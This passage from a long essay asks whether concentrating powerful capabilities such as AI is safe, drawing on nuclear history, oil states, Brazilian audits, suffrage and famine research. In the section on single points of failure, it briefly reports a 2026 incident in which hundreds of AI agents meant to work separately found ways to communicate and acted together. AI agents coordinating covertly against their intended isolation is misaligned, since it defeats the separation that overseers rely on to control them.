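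In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life, and that resolving the doubt would have taken another ten years. He thinks the Manhattan Project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, to keep Nazi Germany from being the only country with the bomb. So although a monopoly can end a race, fear that a rival will gain one is among the strongest reasons to race.

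The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in September 2026, used the history of the atomic bomb to question whether a monopoly is safe. He pointed out that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States alone had them. Countries showed restraint after the Soviet Union and others acquired their own, and he suggested that the same might be true of AI.

The observation is correct, but it rests on a single case. The United States dropped both bombs within a few days, at the end of a world war that had already killed tens of millions of people. It then kept its monopoly for four more years without using another, so the same monopoly is also an example of restraint. The later peace may owe much to luck. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50% chance of avoiding a nuclear war with each other, though other scholars think the danger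 was always very low.

Basu's example also applies better to states than to terrorists. A government that uses a nuclear weapon can expect retaliation, but a cult that secretly releases a virus may never be identified, and its members may want to die. Even if the world were safer with three nuclear powers than with one, it would not follow that it would be safer with a million owners of machines that can design pathogens.

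### Nobody to correct a mistake

An actor with a monopoly on power can also be wrong, and Bostrom grants that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country would be left to show that something else worked better.

The same problem affects technical judgements. In 1954 American scientists expected a secret nuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield about six megatons because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside scientists might have made the same mistake, but secrecy kept most of them from checking for it. AI developers can be surprised too. In the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work separately found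 ways to communicate and acted together. Keeping terrorists away from AI would not prevent that kind of failure.

Restricting a weapon to a few people also makes each person's conduct more important. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had kept its weapons away from terrorists, but that gave little protection when the threat came from people inside the system.

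*Resilience via fragmented power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that concentrated power makes existential catastrophe possible. If power were fragmented, no small group could dominate or destroy everyone else. The essay counts terrorists with a plague as concentrated power, since a few people would have enormous destructive force. On this view, the aim should be a world in which nobody has that much force, which is attractive if defences such as vaccines and air filters can keep up with the weapons. But Bostrom points out that some weapons may have no adequate defence, in which case spreading access gives each new owner the power to kill everyone else.

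### Few holders with many overseers

Most arguments for concentration are about how many people can use a dangerous capability. They do not show that the few who have access should be free from oversight. A bank, for example, lets very few employees open the vault but still audits them.

Bostrom's proposal for biology is similar. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored providers to make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. Scientists could still order DNA, but could not secretly make a virus at home. Hendrycks and colleagues propose much the same for AI. Developers would check who their customers were and let them use the most dangerous systems only through controlled online services. In their ideal outcome, either nobody has extremely dangerous systems or a "democratically accountable body" controls them and uses them only for the public's wellbeing.

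The overseers need some power of their own. 80,000 Hours suggests that when the best AI systems are unsafe to release widely, developers could share them with several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. Those parties could use AI as good as the developer's to check what the developer told them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes central bodies to prevent catastrophes, along with independent overseers who have subpoena power, and publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens would not depend entirely on companies. Bostrom describes surveillance systems that would operate only if multiple independent parties agreed, and would show each official only the information they legitimately needed. He does not claim to know how likely anyone is to achieve this.

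Dean Ball applies the idea of a balance of power to AI. He accepts that a few serious risks require collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible, with individuals keeping broad control over almost every other use of AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) similarly argues that AI can be safe without restricting advanced systems to the government and a few laboratories. A government could forbid people to design viruses with AI and still let them use it to get legal advice or investigate the government.

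The table separates how many people have a dangerous capability from whether they must answer to others for how they use it.

| | Strong accountability | Weak accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people have the capability** | Monitored DNA providers. Terrorists have little access, and overseers can punish abuse. The main danger is that the holders escape or capture their overseers. | A secret programme run by a ruler or company. Terrorists have little access, but the public has no protection against abuse or neglect. |
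| **Many people have the capability** | Licensed users whom the police can trace. Punishment deters most people, but not an attacker who is willing to die. | A leaked pathogen-designing system that anybody can use anonymously. Almost nothing stops a determined attacker. |

In the bottom left cell, accountability has little effect on someone who doesn't care about its penalties. Only denying such a person access or catching the attack in time will help. The top right cell excludes terrorists but gives the people in charge no reason to look after everyone else. Only the top left cell protects against both terrorists and leaders who neglect the public.

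### Whether the arrangement can last

The central question is whether a few people can control a very powerful capability and still be accountable to the public. If they can, the safety argument for concentrating power supports strict limits on access but gives no reason to accept unaccountable rulers. Otherwise, the public may have to choose between the risk of mass attacks and the risk of neglect or tyranny.

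A check can matter even when very few people hold power. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine was out of contact with Moscow while American ships dropped small depth charges around it. Launching its nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain down. A submarine with the same rules but without Arkhipov might have launched. The incident supports requiring more people to consent, but it also shows that the outcome can depend on whether one of them is willing to refuse.

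Democracies already let a few people control nuclear weapons while voters can still remove the president. This is encouraging, but the most capable AI systems might also be able to collect revenue and run ministries, which nuclear weapons cannot do. Restricting access to keep these systems from terrorists could therefore let the few who control them replace the people who would have to enforce a subpoena against them.

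## Evidence from states that do not need their people's work or taxes

Every government has needed soldiers and officials, but some have barely needed taxpayers. A state that sells oil can pay for its army and its palaces even if most of its people are too ill to work. Political scientists call these rentier states, because they live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes from their people's work. Rentier states are the model for the intelligence curse and the closest historical test of the claim that rulers neglect people they do not need.

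### Two opposite predictions

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog point out in *From Rents to Welfare* (2023) that theories of oil states contradict each other. One tradition, based mostly on the Middle East, predicts that rulers will buy political quiet with free schools, hospitals and other benefits. The other, which includes Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, predicts that rulers will keep the money, because educating people adds little to oil revenue and educated people may organise against the ruler.

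Most statistical studies that Eibl and Hertog review support the gloomier prediction. They link oil and other resources to lower spending on health and education, fewer children in secondary school and more deaths among young children. But most of these studies compare countries with similar average incomes, which can make oil states look worse than they are.

Comparing oil-rich countries with other countries at the same income can make oil seem to have harmed education when it may have helped. Suppose a country with an average income of $1,000 has 20% of its teenagers in school. It finds oil, average income rises to $10,000, and enrolment rises to 35%. That looks low beside an industrial country with the same income and 80% enrolment, but without the oil, enrolment might have stayed at 20%. A few studies that try to avoid this problem find that natural resources improved health and education.

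If the argument from unaccountable power is right, rulers will withhold benefits they could easily afford, even if oil has made no one poorer. An industrial country is a useful benchmark for testing this, but an imperfect one, because training teachers and building schools takes years even when money is plentiful.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person. Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 under Sultan Qaboos. In Equatorial Guinea, where President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage controls the oil money, they report that infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

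These figures measure different things. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday, while child mortality normally counts deaths before the fifth. Eibl and Hertog also appear to have swapped the two labels. Their numbers for Oman are close to the World Bank's infant mortality estimates, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*. Their 2010 number for Equatorial Guinea matches the under-five rate in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*.

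The table uses comparable figures. It also draws on FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* and on United Nations estimates copied in IndexMundi's *Oman* and IndexMundi's *Equatorial Guinea*. The series for Equatorial Guinea start in 1982, so they cannot confirm the figure of 263 for 1971.

| Deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 1982 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman, before age one | 156.9 | 71.5 | 9.5 |
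| Equatorial Guinea, before age one | No estimate | 129.1 | 75.1 |
| Oman, before age five | 216.4 | 90.7 | 11.7 |
| Equatorial Guinea, before age five | No estimate | 200.4 | 109.4 |

In the original figures, Equatorial Guinea's rate in 2010 appeared to be twelve times as high as Oman's. On a consistent measure, it was still eight or nine times as high.

The comparison also needs to start later for Equatorial Guinea, which did not produce oil on a large scale until the mid-1990s and was simply a poor country for most of the period. Oman's under-five mortality fell by 71% in the 15 years after Qaboos took power in 1970, compared with 36% for Equatorial Guinea in the 15 years after 1995. Equatorial Guinea's rate has continued to fall, and UNICEF put it at 68 deaths per 1,000 live births in 2024. UNICEF's *Oman* gives 10.3 for Oman.

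Some of Oman's progress would probably have happened without Qaboos. The World Bank estimates that average child mortality in the Middle East and North Africa fell from 206 in 1970 to 27 in 2010. Oman started above that average and finished at less than half of it. IndexMundi also shows Oman's rate falling by more than a third during the 1960s, when the government spent almost nothing on health.

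### Why Oman began to spend

Oman was earning oil money before it had many clinics. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, hated debt and distrusted schools, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75% of spending to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

In 1965 a rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebels mainly complained that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew and neighbouring countries' living standards rose. By 1968 they were openly Marxist and wanted to overthrow the national government. When a second group attacked the army in the north in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

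The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Total spending more than doubled by 1971, but oil income was also growing, so spending was still only 92% of revenue. Qaboos could fund both schools and soldiers. In 1975 he spent 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

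Eibl and Hertog drew this account partly from confidential British diplomatic records, in which Qaboos linked rapid development to the stability of his rule. They accept that the records may be biased. Britain's influence also makes Oman unusual, but they find that similar threats preceded rapid welfare expansion in other Arabian monarchies, including some without a palace coup or a colonial presence.

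The threat of revolution frightened Said's son and foreign backers into replacing him, but it did not make Said generous. A ruler may therefore ignore a strong incentive to help the public, in which case the incentive works only if someone else can remove him.

### Testing the explanation on other countries

To find out whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used worldwide data on health and schooling since 1950. They looked for organised mass movements that posed a substantial threat to a regime, and separated those trying to take over the central government from those trying to secede. They expected only the first kind to produce national welfare programmes, since new hospitals may satisfy people who want a better government but do less for people who want their own country.

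Eibl and Hertog compared each threatened country with a statistical stand-in, which they built from countries that had not faced such a threat and matched to the threatened country's earlier path. They estimated the threat's effect as the difference between the two over the next 15 years. The table gives the average effect of a threat to the central government. The two equality scores run from 0 to 4 and measure how widely people can get good basic health care and schooling.

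| Outcome | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Equality in health care | +0.25 | No clear effect |
| Equality in education | +0.22 | −0.09 (weak evidence) |
| Primary enrolment | +9.7 percentage points | −5.9 percentage points |
| Secondary enrolment | +15.0 percentage points | No clear effect |

Separatist threats had no consistent effect in oil-rich countries. For example, equality in education improved, but primary enrolment fell by about nine percentage points. Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers provide welfare when they have both a reason to win over the population and the money to do it. A poor government facing revolutionaries has the reason but may spend all its money on troops. Physical repression increased after both revolutionary and separatist threats, in rich and poor states, so oil-rich rulers seem to have used welfare alongside force.

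The evidence comes from few cases. Only nine threatened oil-rich countries contribute to the secondary enrolment result and only seven to the primary enrolment result, which a second statistical method did not confirm. The main findings held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether oil-rich rulers who faced no threat provided less welfare than rulers without oil.

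Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found nearly the opposite, that governments with oil or aid tended to cut public goods under revolutionary pressure. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Eibl and Hertog find that most improvements take a few years to appear because fighting disrupts schools and clinics. A study of governments' immediate reactions might therefore find only the cuts. In both accounts, rulers change what they provide to the public in response to danger, not out of kindness.

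But Oman's government went on providing generous public services after left-wing movements had virtually disappeared there by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting a programme gives opponents something to rally around. Oman's case weakens the claim that a regime will take back its concessions as soon as it feels safe, although a sultan who remembers a revolt may never feel entirely safe.

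### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Oil could also hurt the public indirectly by helping rulers avoid accountability, as the political scientist Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low and reward its supporters, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends the money.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other lasting differences between countries. A country might have been autocratic for reasons that long predated its oil. They collected data going back as far as 1800 and examined whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. Democracy and resource income seemed to move in opposite directions in only 8 of 53 resource-reliant countries. They rose and fell together in 19, and the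 other 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agree that there is no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one from about 1980. Much of the long record provides little evidence about oil's effects, since no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

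Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies took much of the oil profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Until these changes, many rulers did not have enough oil money to reduce their dependence on the public.

Andersen and Ross also object to comparing a country only with its own past, because a country can become more democratic and still fall behind others. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states changed much more. After 1980, countries producing less than $100 worth of oil per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing more. With the dividing line at $500, countries below it became democratic at five times the rate of those above it.

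The estimated effect of oil on a country's level of democracy is smaller than these ratios suggest. Assuming that the effect of oil changed in 1980, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they assume the change came in 1984, the estimated drop is 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low because the figures average autocracies together with democracies, where other studies find that oil has no average effect.

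Andersen and Ross believe that nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, so governments gained a larger share of a much larger sum. Either way, having oil did not seem to strengthen autocrats while foreign companies were taking much of the profit. Similarly, if foreigners own a country's AI industry, its government might be short of money and its citizens might have little bargaining power, because the profits would go to people whom neither can control.

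### Windfalls in Brazilian towns

Comparisons between countries cannot fully isolate the effects of oil, because countries such as Norway and Nigeria differ in many other ways. Brazilian municipalities share national laws and electoral rules, so researchers can study how extra money affects local governments while those institutions stay fixed.

*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) studied Brazilian towns that receive oil revenue. Much of Brazil's oil lies offshore, so a town can receive this money even if few of its residents work in the industry. Local governments in towns with more oil collected more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and administrative records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes had improved much less than the reported spending implied, if at all.

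Oil-rich towns might still differ from their neighbours in other ways. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) instead compares almost identical towns just above and just below the population thresholds at which federal transfers jump. Larger transfers led to more corruption, as measured by federal audits, and to less educated candidates for mayor.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see the services they receive but do not know exactly how much money the mayor had. If voters are content with services that cost 80, a mayor with a budget of 100 can steal 20 and still satisfy them, while a mayor with 120 can steal 40. The chance to steal more also attracts less able candidates, who give up less by leaving their other work, so the mayor faces weaker opponents.

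The studies show that the vote can be a weak protection when a government's money comes from outside local taxes. People who pay a local tax notice when it rises and may ask what they got for it. If the money comes from an oil field or the federal government, they may not know there is anything to ask about. These mayors still had to win elections, so the studies do not show what an unaccountable ruler would do.

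### Institutions that came before the oil

Norway has had far better results. Its government saves oil revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the healthiest and richest people in the world. When companies found oil there in the late 1960s, the country already had a stable democracy, working courts, a competent civil service with little corruption, and a press that watched how the government spent its money.

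Other countries seem to fit this pattern. *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most of the countries it studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Countries with strong institutions also tend to be richer and better educated, so their institutions may not be the only reason they stayed democratic.

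Norway is only a partial test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people. Despite its oil, the state still needs ordinary taxpayers for much of its revenue, and it still needs police officers and officials to enforce its laws. But Norway does show that elected governments can manage a huge windfall for the public's benefit when voters know about the money and can punish anyone who wastes it.

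### What carries over to AI

Oil states still need workers, guards and buyers, but these need not be their own citizens. Several Gulf monarchies rely so heavily on foreign workers that foreigners outnumber citizens. Citizens there receive the most generous benefits, while employers and officials can send foreign workers home. These welfare states are therefore most generous to people whose loyalty the rulers need, even though they look like exceptions to the argument. AI that did the foreign workers' jobs would remove another group with some bargaining power.

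Every oil state has also existed alongside countries that still needed their own people. Those countries buy the oil, and they have trained doctors, developed vaccines and given jobs to emigrants from badly governed oil states. If AI made human labour unnecessary everywhere, people in a neglected country would have fewer places to turn for help. Their rulers also would not have to prepare for the oil running out.

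The largest difference may be in how risky repression is. In Eibl and Hertog's account, rulers use welfare to keep the peace partly because, if they use force, soldiers may defect and violence may spread. In an invented example of how AI could change that choice, a ruler has an income of 100 and a 20% chance of losing it all to a revolt.

- Clinics and schools cost 10 and cut the risk to 5%. They save the ruler an expected 15, for a gain of 5.
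- Extra troops cost 10 and cut the risk to 12%. They save 8, for a loss of 2.
- Autonomous weapons cost 2 and cut the risk to 1%. They save 19, for a gain of 17.

The ruler builds clinics and schools only if he lacks the weapons. Once he has them, his expected loss from the remaining risk is 1, so he will not spend 10 on welfare to reduce it further. A government that had such weapons and cared only about survival would not have built schools in response to Oman's rebellion.

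However, AI could also make welfare cheaper. If AI doctors and tutors reduced the cost of the same services from 10 to 0.5, and these services still removed three quarters of the remaining risk, they would save the ruler 0.75, which is more than their cost, so he would provide them after all. AI could also make up for a lack of trained staff. Eibl and Hertog describe Equatorial Guinea's government, outside its security services, as embryonic, and even a well-meaning successor to Obiang would need years to train nurses and administrators. A government with capable AI could run clinics almost at once, so it could hardly blame a shortage of staff if it still left children to die of treatable diseases.

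## Evidence on whether accountability improves how power is used

Term limits test accountability more cleanly than comparisons between oil states do. When the law bars a mayor from running again, voters can no longer vote him out, but the town, its budget and its courts stay the same. If he then behaves worse, his earlier good behaviour was partly due to the voters' power to remove him.

Elections could also improve government just by replacing bad politicians with better ones. That would not establish premise 2, which claims that powerful people behave better because others can penalise them. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects, with varying success.

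### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how towns chosen by lottery had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports for 476 towns to add up the money lost to theft, inflated invoices and rigged contracts. In one town, officials advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother managed to bid.

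Ferraz and Finan found that Brazilian mayors in their first term, who could run for reelection, lost 5.5% of the audited money to corruption, compared with 7.4% for mayors in their last term. They estimated the difference at 27%, or about $55,000 per town.

They explain it with a simple model. A dishonest mayor in his first term can take a bribe worth r and lose the next election, or turn it down and win. He turns it down if

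r ≤ δ(μ + E)

Here μ is the bribe he can expect in a second term, E is what he gets out of holding office, and δ is how much he values the future compared with the present. If μ is 50, E is 30 and δ is 0.75, he refuses any bribe up to 60. The prospect of re-election gives him a reason to act honestly for his first four years, but it doesn't change his motives, so he takes whatever he can get in his second term, when he has no further election to lose.

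A lottery determined which towns the auditors visited, but not which mayors were in their last term, so something else about those mayors or their towns could explain the difference. Ferraz and Finan tested several of these explanations by changing which mayors they compared.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it | How much less first-term mayors lost (percentage points of audited funds) |
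|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | All 476 towns | 1.9 |
| Towns that re-elect mayors tolerate more corruption | Towns where the incumbent narrowly won or narrowly lost | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| Re-elected mayors are more skilled politicians | Last-term mayors and first-term mayors who later won re-election | 4.0 |
| Mayors learn to steal with practice | Last-term mayors and first-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 |

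The estimates from close elections are imprecise, and the lowest of them could easily be due to chance. But the gap did not shrink in any of these comparisons, and it should have if one of the other explanations were correct.

The auditors also recorded mismanagement that voters would rarely notice, such as badly stored medicine. First-term and last-term mayors did equally badly on this. If last-term mayors were more corrupt because they had more practice at breaking rules, they should have mismanaged more too, so the result counts against that explanation. It also suggests that elections improve only the conduct voters can see.

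An election also reduces corruption only if the mayor might lose it. Where the mayor's party held only 9% of town council seats, the share of funds lost to corruption was 8.8 percentage points higher under last-term mayors than under first-term mayors. Where the party held 55%, there was no difference, apparently because first-term mayors with that much support felt safe enough to steal too.

Accountability seems to have made mayors work harder as well as steal less. As elections approached, first-term mayors became more likely than last-term mayors to win federal grants for projects such as roads and clinics. Other researchers found that Bolsa Escola, a federal programme of payments to poor families, worked much better in towns whose mayors could stand for re-election.

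Even so, the auditors found no corruption in more than 92% of the money that last-term mayors handled. These mayors still had to worry about auditors and prosecutors, and most would go on living among the people they had governed. A defender of secure rulers could take the figure as evidence that most people behave decently without the threat of losing office, but it doesn't show how they would behave if the other checks were removed too.

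### Fear of the auditors

The audits themselves provide an even better experiment, because a lottery decided which towns were audited. Some towns were drawn more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and officials there were 20% more likely to face legal action.

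A previous audit could have reduced corruption by helping voters remove corrupt mayors. In an earlier study of the same programme, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan showed that voters did punish such mayors when the findings came out before an election. However, corruption also fell by 7.5% in towns with local media when auditors visited one more neighbouring town. Voters there had learned nothing new about their own mayor, who had probably just become more worried that he would be audited next.

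Two experiments that Avis and colleagues describe come closer to isolating the effect of this fear. In 2009 Brazil's audit agency told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. The share of their contracts that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken randomly varied villages' chances of an audit before a national infrastructure project began. About 24% of reported spending went missing, but making an audit certain reduced the missing share by 8 percentage points. In both cases the threat of an audit changed before voters could choose better people, so better choices by voters cannot explain much of the improvement.

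Brazilian mayors seem to have feared the courts more than the voters. Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' choices to estimate that legal penalties accounted for 72% of the reduction in corruption. An earlier draft, which used a different version of the model, attributed 94% to all penalties other than losing votes. The exact figure is therefore not very reliable, but both estimates attribute less of the reduction to voters than to other penalties.

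This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain powerful people without relying on elections. But these auditors worked for a federal government that no mayor controlled, whereas a national ruler can often choose the auditors and the judges.

Studies of American governors find a larger role for elections, and for selection. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not a founder of selectorate theory) and Rose, 2011) uses differences in states' term limits. Some second-term governors can stand again and others cannot, so comparing them shows the effect of accountability. Comparing governors in different terms who have the same eligibility to stand again shows how much better the reelected ones are.

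Using a model to separate the two effects, Aruoba and colleagues estimated that the chance of re-election raised the share of governors who made a serious effort in their first term by 13 percentage points, and that the share of good governors rose by 8 points between the first term and the second. They measured effort by voters' approval, which a governor can also win through charm or a strong economy.

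### Giving more people the vote

Reducing theft by mayors may still do little for the public. Studies of child deaths test accountability's effect on welfare more directly, but they cannot separate it from the effects of everything else that changes when people gain the vote.

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) compares what happened in each state before and after the change. Legislators altered how they voted almost immediately, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money went to door-to-door hygiene campaigns, at a time when scientists had only recently learned how germs spread. Child mortality fell by between 8% and 15%, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. These results are evidence against James Mill's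 argument that women did not need the vote because their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands.

Fathers could already vote, and presumably they also wanted their children to live. If Miller is right, sharing a household with voters did not protect women's interests as well as voting did. But women had also led private hygiene campaigns before they could vote, so a strong women's movement might have brought a state both suffrage and cleaner homes. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because public spending jumped suddenly, and a movement that had been growing for decades would probably have had more gradual effects.

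In *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kudamatsu (2012) found that infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12% of the average, in countries that became democratic after 1990. National death rates can change because different women are having children, so he used surveys from 28 countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after democratization.

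Infant mortality fell where voters had replaced their leader. With a couple of exceptions, it did not fall where a dictator held multiparty elections and won them, or where a new leader took over undemocratically. Leaders who had seen voters remove their predecessors may have feared voters more, or voters may have chosen better leaders. Kudamatsu's comparison does not show which explanation is right.

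*Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024) covers 61 transitions to democracy and finds no significant effect on child mortality on average. Deaths fell faster than expected in 21 countries and more slowly in 8, with no measurable difference in the other 32. After the transition, child deaths were 29% below the estimate for continued authoritarian rule in Madagascar and almost 50% above it in Chile. These estimates depend on a guess about what the old regime would have done, and a dictatorship that had been reducing child deaths quickly might not have kept up the pace. Still, the lack of a visible effect in half the countries weakens the claim that democracy reliably saves children.

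### Growth and famine

Democracy may also help people gradually by raising their incomes. This is difficult to study because countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, so growth afterwards may only be recovery. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) adjusts for each country's earlier economic path and for lasting differences between countries. It estimates that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run, apparently through more investment, more schooling and better health.

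Markus Eberhardt found that dropping a few observations could change this result noticeably. When he allowed the effect to differ between countries, he still found a lasting benefit, but only about half as large. Either estimate makes it hard to argue that voters generally hold an economy back, though we can't tell from them who received the extra income. They also don't separate the effect of leaders' fear of losing office from that of the freer courts and newspapers that democracies tend to have.

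The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, partly because elected rulers fear losing office. He argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that famines are fairly easy to prevent, because they usually affect a small part of the population and a government can give those people work or money to buy food. Rulers do not go hungry themselves, but in a democracy they face criticism in newspapers and possible defeat in elections if they fail to act. Bengal had a major famine under British rule in 1943, and India has had none on that scale since it became an independent democracy.

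A free press also tells rulers what is happening. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The government kept taking grain from starving villages, and tens of millions of people died.

Critics of Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies have cited counterexamples, including Bihar in India in 1966–67, Bangladesh in 1974 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that too few people died for the event to count as a famine, or that the country was hardly a functioning democracy. Some of these replies are reasonable, but the claim would mean little if any country that let people starve no longer counted as a democracy. All three cases are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that elected governments with a free press are much less likely to let a famine become enormous.

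Sen never claimed that democracy ended ordinary hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused. A famine is sudden and embarrasses a government, whereas undernourished children die a few at a time and seldom make the news. Voters in Brazil similarly seem to have discouraged theft they could see, but not the poor storage of medicine.

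### Managers whom nobody can buy out

Company managers are not elected by the public, but they can lose their jobs if another company buys theirs. Buyers often look for badly run firms with cheap shares, so the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to run their firms well. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) used these laws in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* to study how managers behave when that threat is weaker.

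The laws applied to companies based on where they were incorporated, which was often not where their factories were. Two factories in the same town could therefore share a local economy while only one had managers with legal protection. This helped Bertrand and Mullainathan separate the effects of a law from those of the local conditions that might have prompted it.

Managers with more protection paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan had looked for signs of empire-building but concluded that managers preferred a quiet life, in which they avoided unpleasant decisions and were generous to the people they worked with.

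Later critics questioned whether the laws had changed managers' security as much as this research assumed. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, pointed out that many companies already had their own takeover defences, that other state laws and court decisions affected how much protection a new law added, and that some companies had lobbied for the laws. Accounting for these factors substantially changed the conclusions of several earlier studies. The quiet life is still a plausible account of what some managers did, but these laws are weaker evidence for it than they once seemed.

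If the account is right, it supports the claim that security changes conduct. But the managers had become less accountable to shareholders, who are not the public. Some of what the shareholders lost went to employees, and workers whose old factories stayed open may have been better off because nobody could buy the company. Customers and people looking for work at a new plant may have done worse.

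Making the head of an AI company more accountable to shareholders could help the public or hurt it. Shareholders might remove a chief executive whose recklessness threatened the value of their shares, but they might also remove one who delayed a profitable product because it was dangerous.

### Whom elected governments follow

Elected governments may not answer equally to everyone. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared what Americans with different incomes told pollsters they wanted with what the government did over about two decades. Affluent people and organised interest groups had considerable influence. The average citizen's preferences made almost no difference once the preferences of those two groups were taken into account.

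Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes it hard to tell which group the government is following. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) looked only at the issues on which the two groups disagreed and found that middle-income Americans got their way nearly as often as the rich did. The "rich" in these surveys were also roughly the best-paid tenth of the population, so the surveys are weak evidence about the influence of billionaires.

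Average citizens may often get what they want only because richer people want it too. This would serve them less well if the rich stopped needing a healthy, educated workforce. The finding does not show that votes are useless, because politicians may never propose measures that would lose them an election, and those measures cannot be counted in a study of proposals.

### Autocracies that did well

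The strongest evidence against a simple link between accountability and welfare comes from autocracies whose people did very well, most importantly China. Under Mao Zedong, China greatly reduced deaths from infectious disease while still very poor. After he died in 1976, his successors opened the economy, and hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty. India held free elections for most of this time and improved more slowly on both counts.

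China's leaders did not have to win elections, but they needed productive workers and promoted local officials partly for delivering growth. They had the interest in a richer country that Olson described. China is good evidence that people can prosper without votes, but we can infer little from it about how people would fare under rulers who do not need their work.

China also had one of the worst famines in history under the same party that improved its health and later its income. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, investigated whether individual rulers cause such differences. This is hard to establish because economies also affect rulers. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains that coups are less likely when growth is good, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. A new leader may therefore arrive just before the economy would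 have recovered anyway.

Jones and Olken studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is usually unrelated to the state of the economy. They found that economic growth changed after these deaths more than chance would explain, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies where leaders faced few constraints. Growth could rise or fall, since a country might lose a terrible ruler or a capable one.

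A free hand lets a good leader achieve more and a bad one do more damage, so this is not clearly an argument for strong leaders. Even if unaccountable rulers governed as well as accountable ones on average, or somewhat better, their results would vary more.

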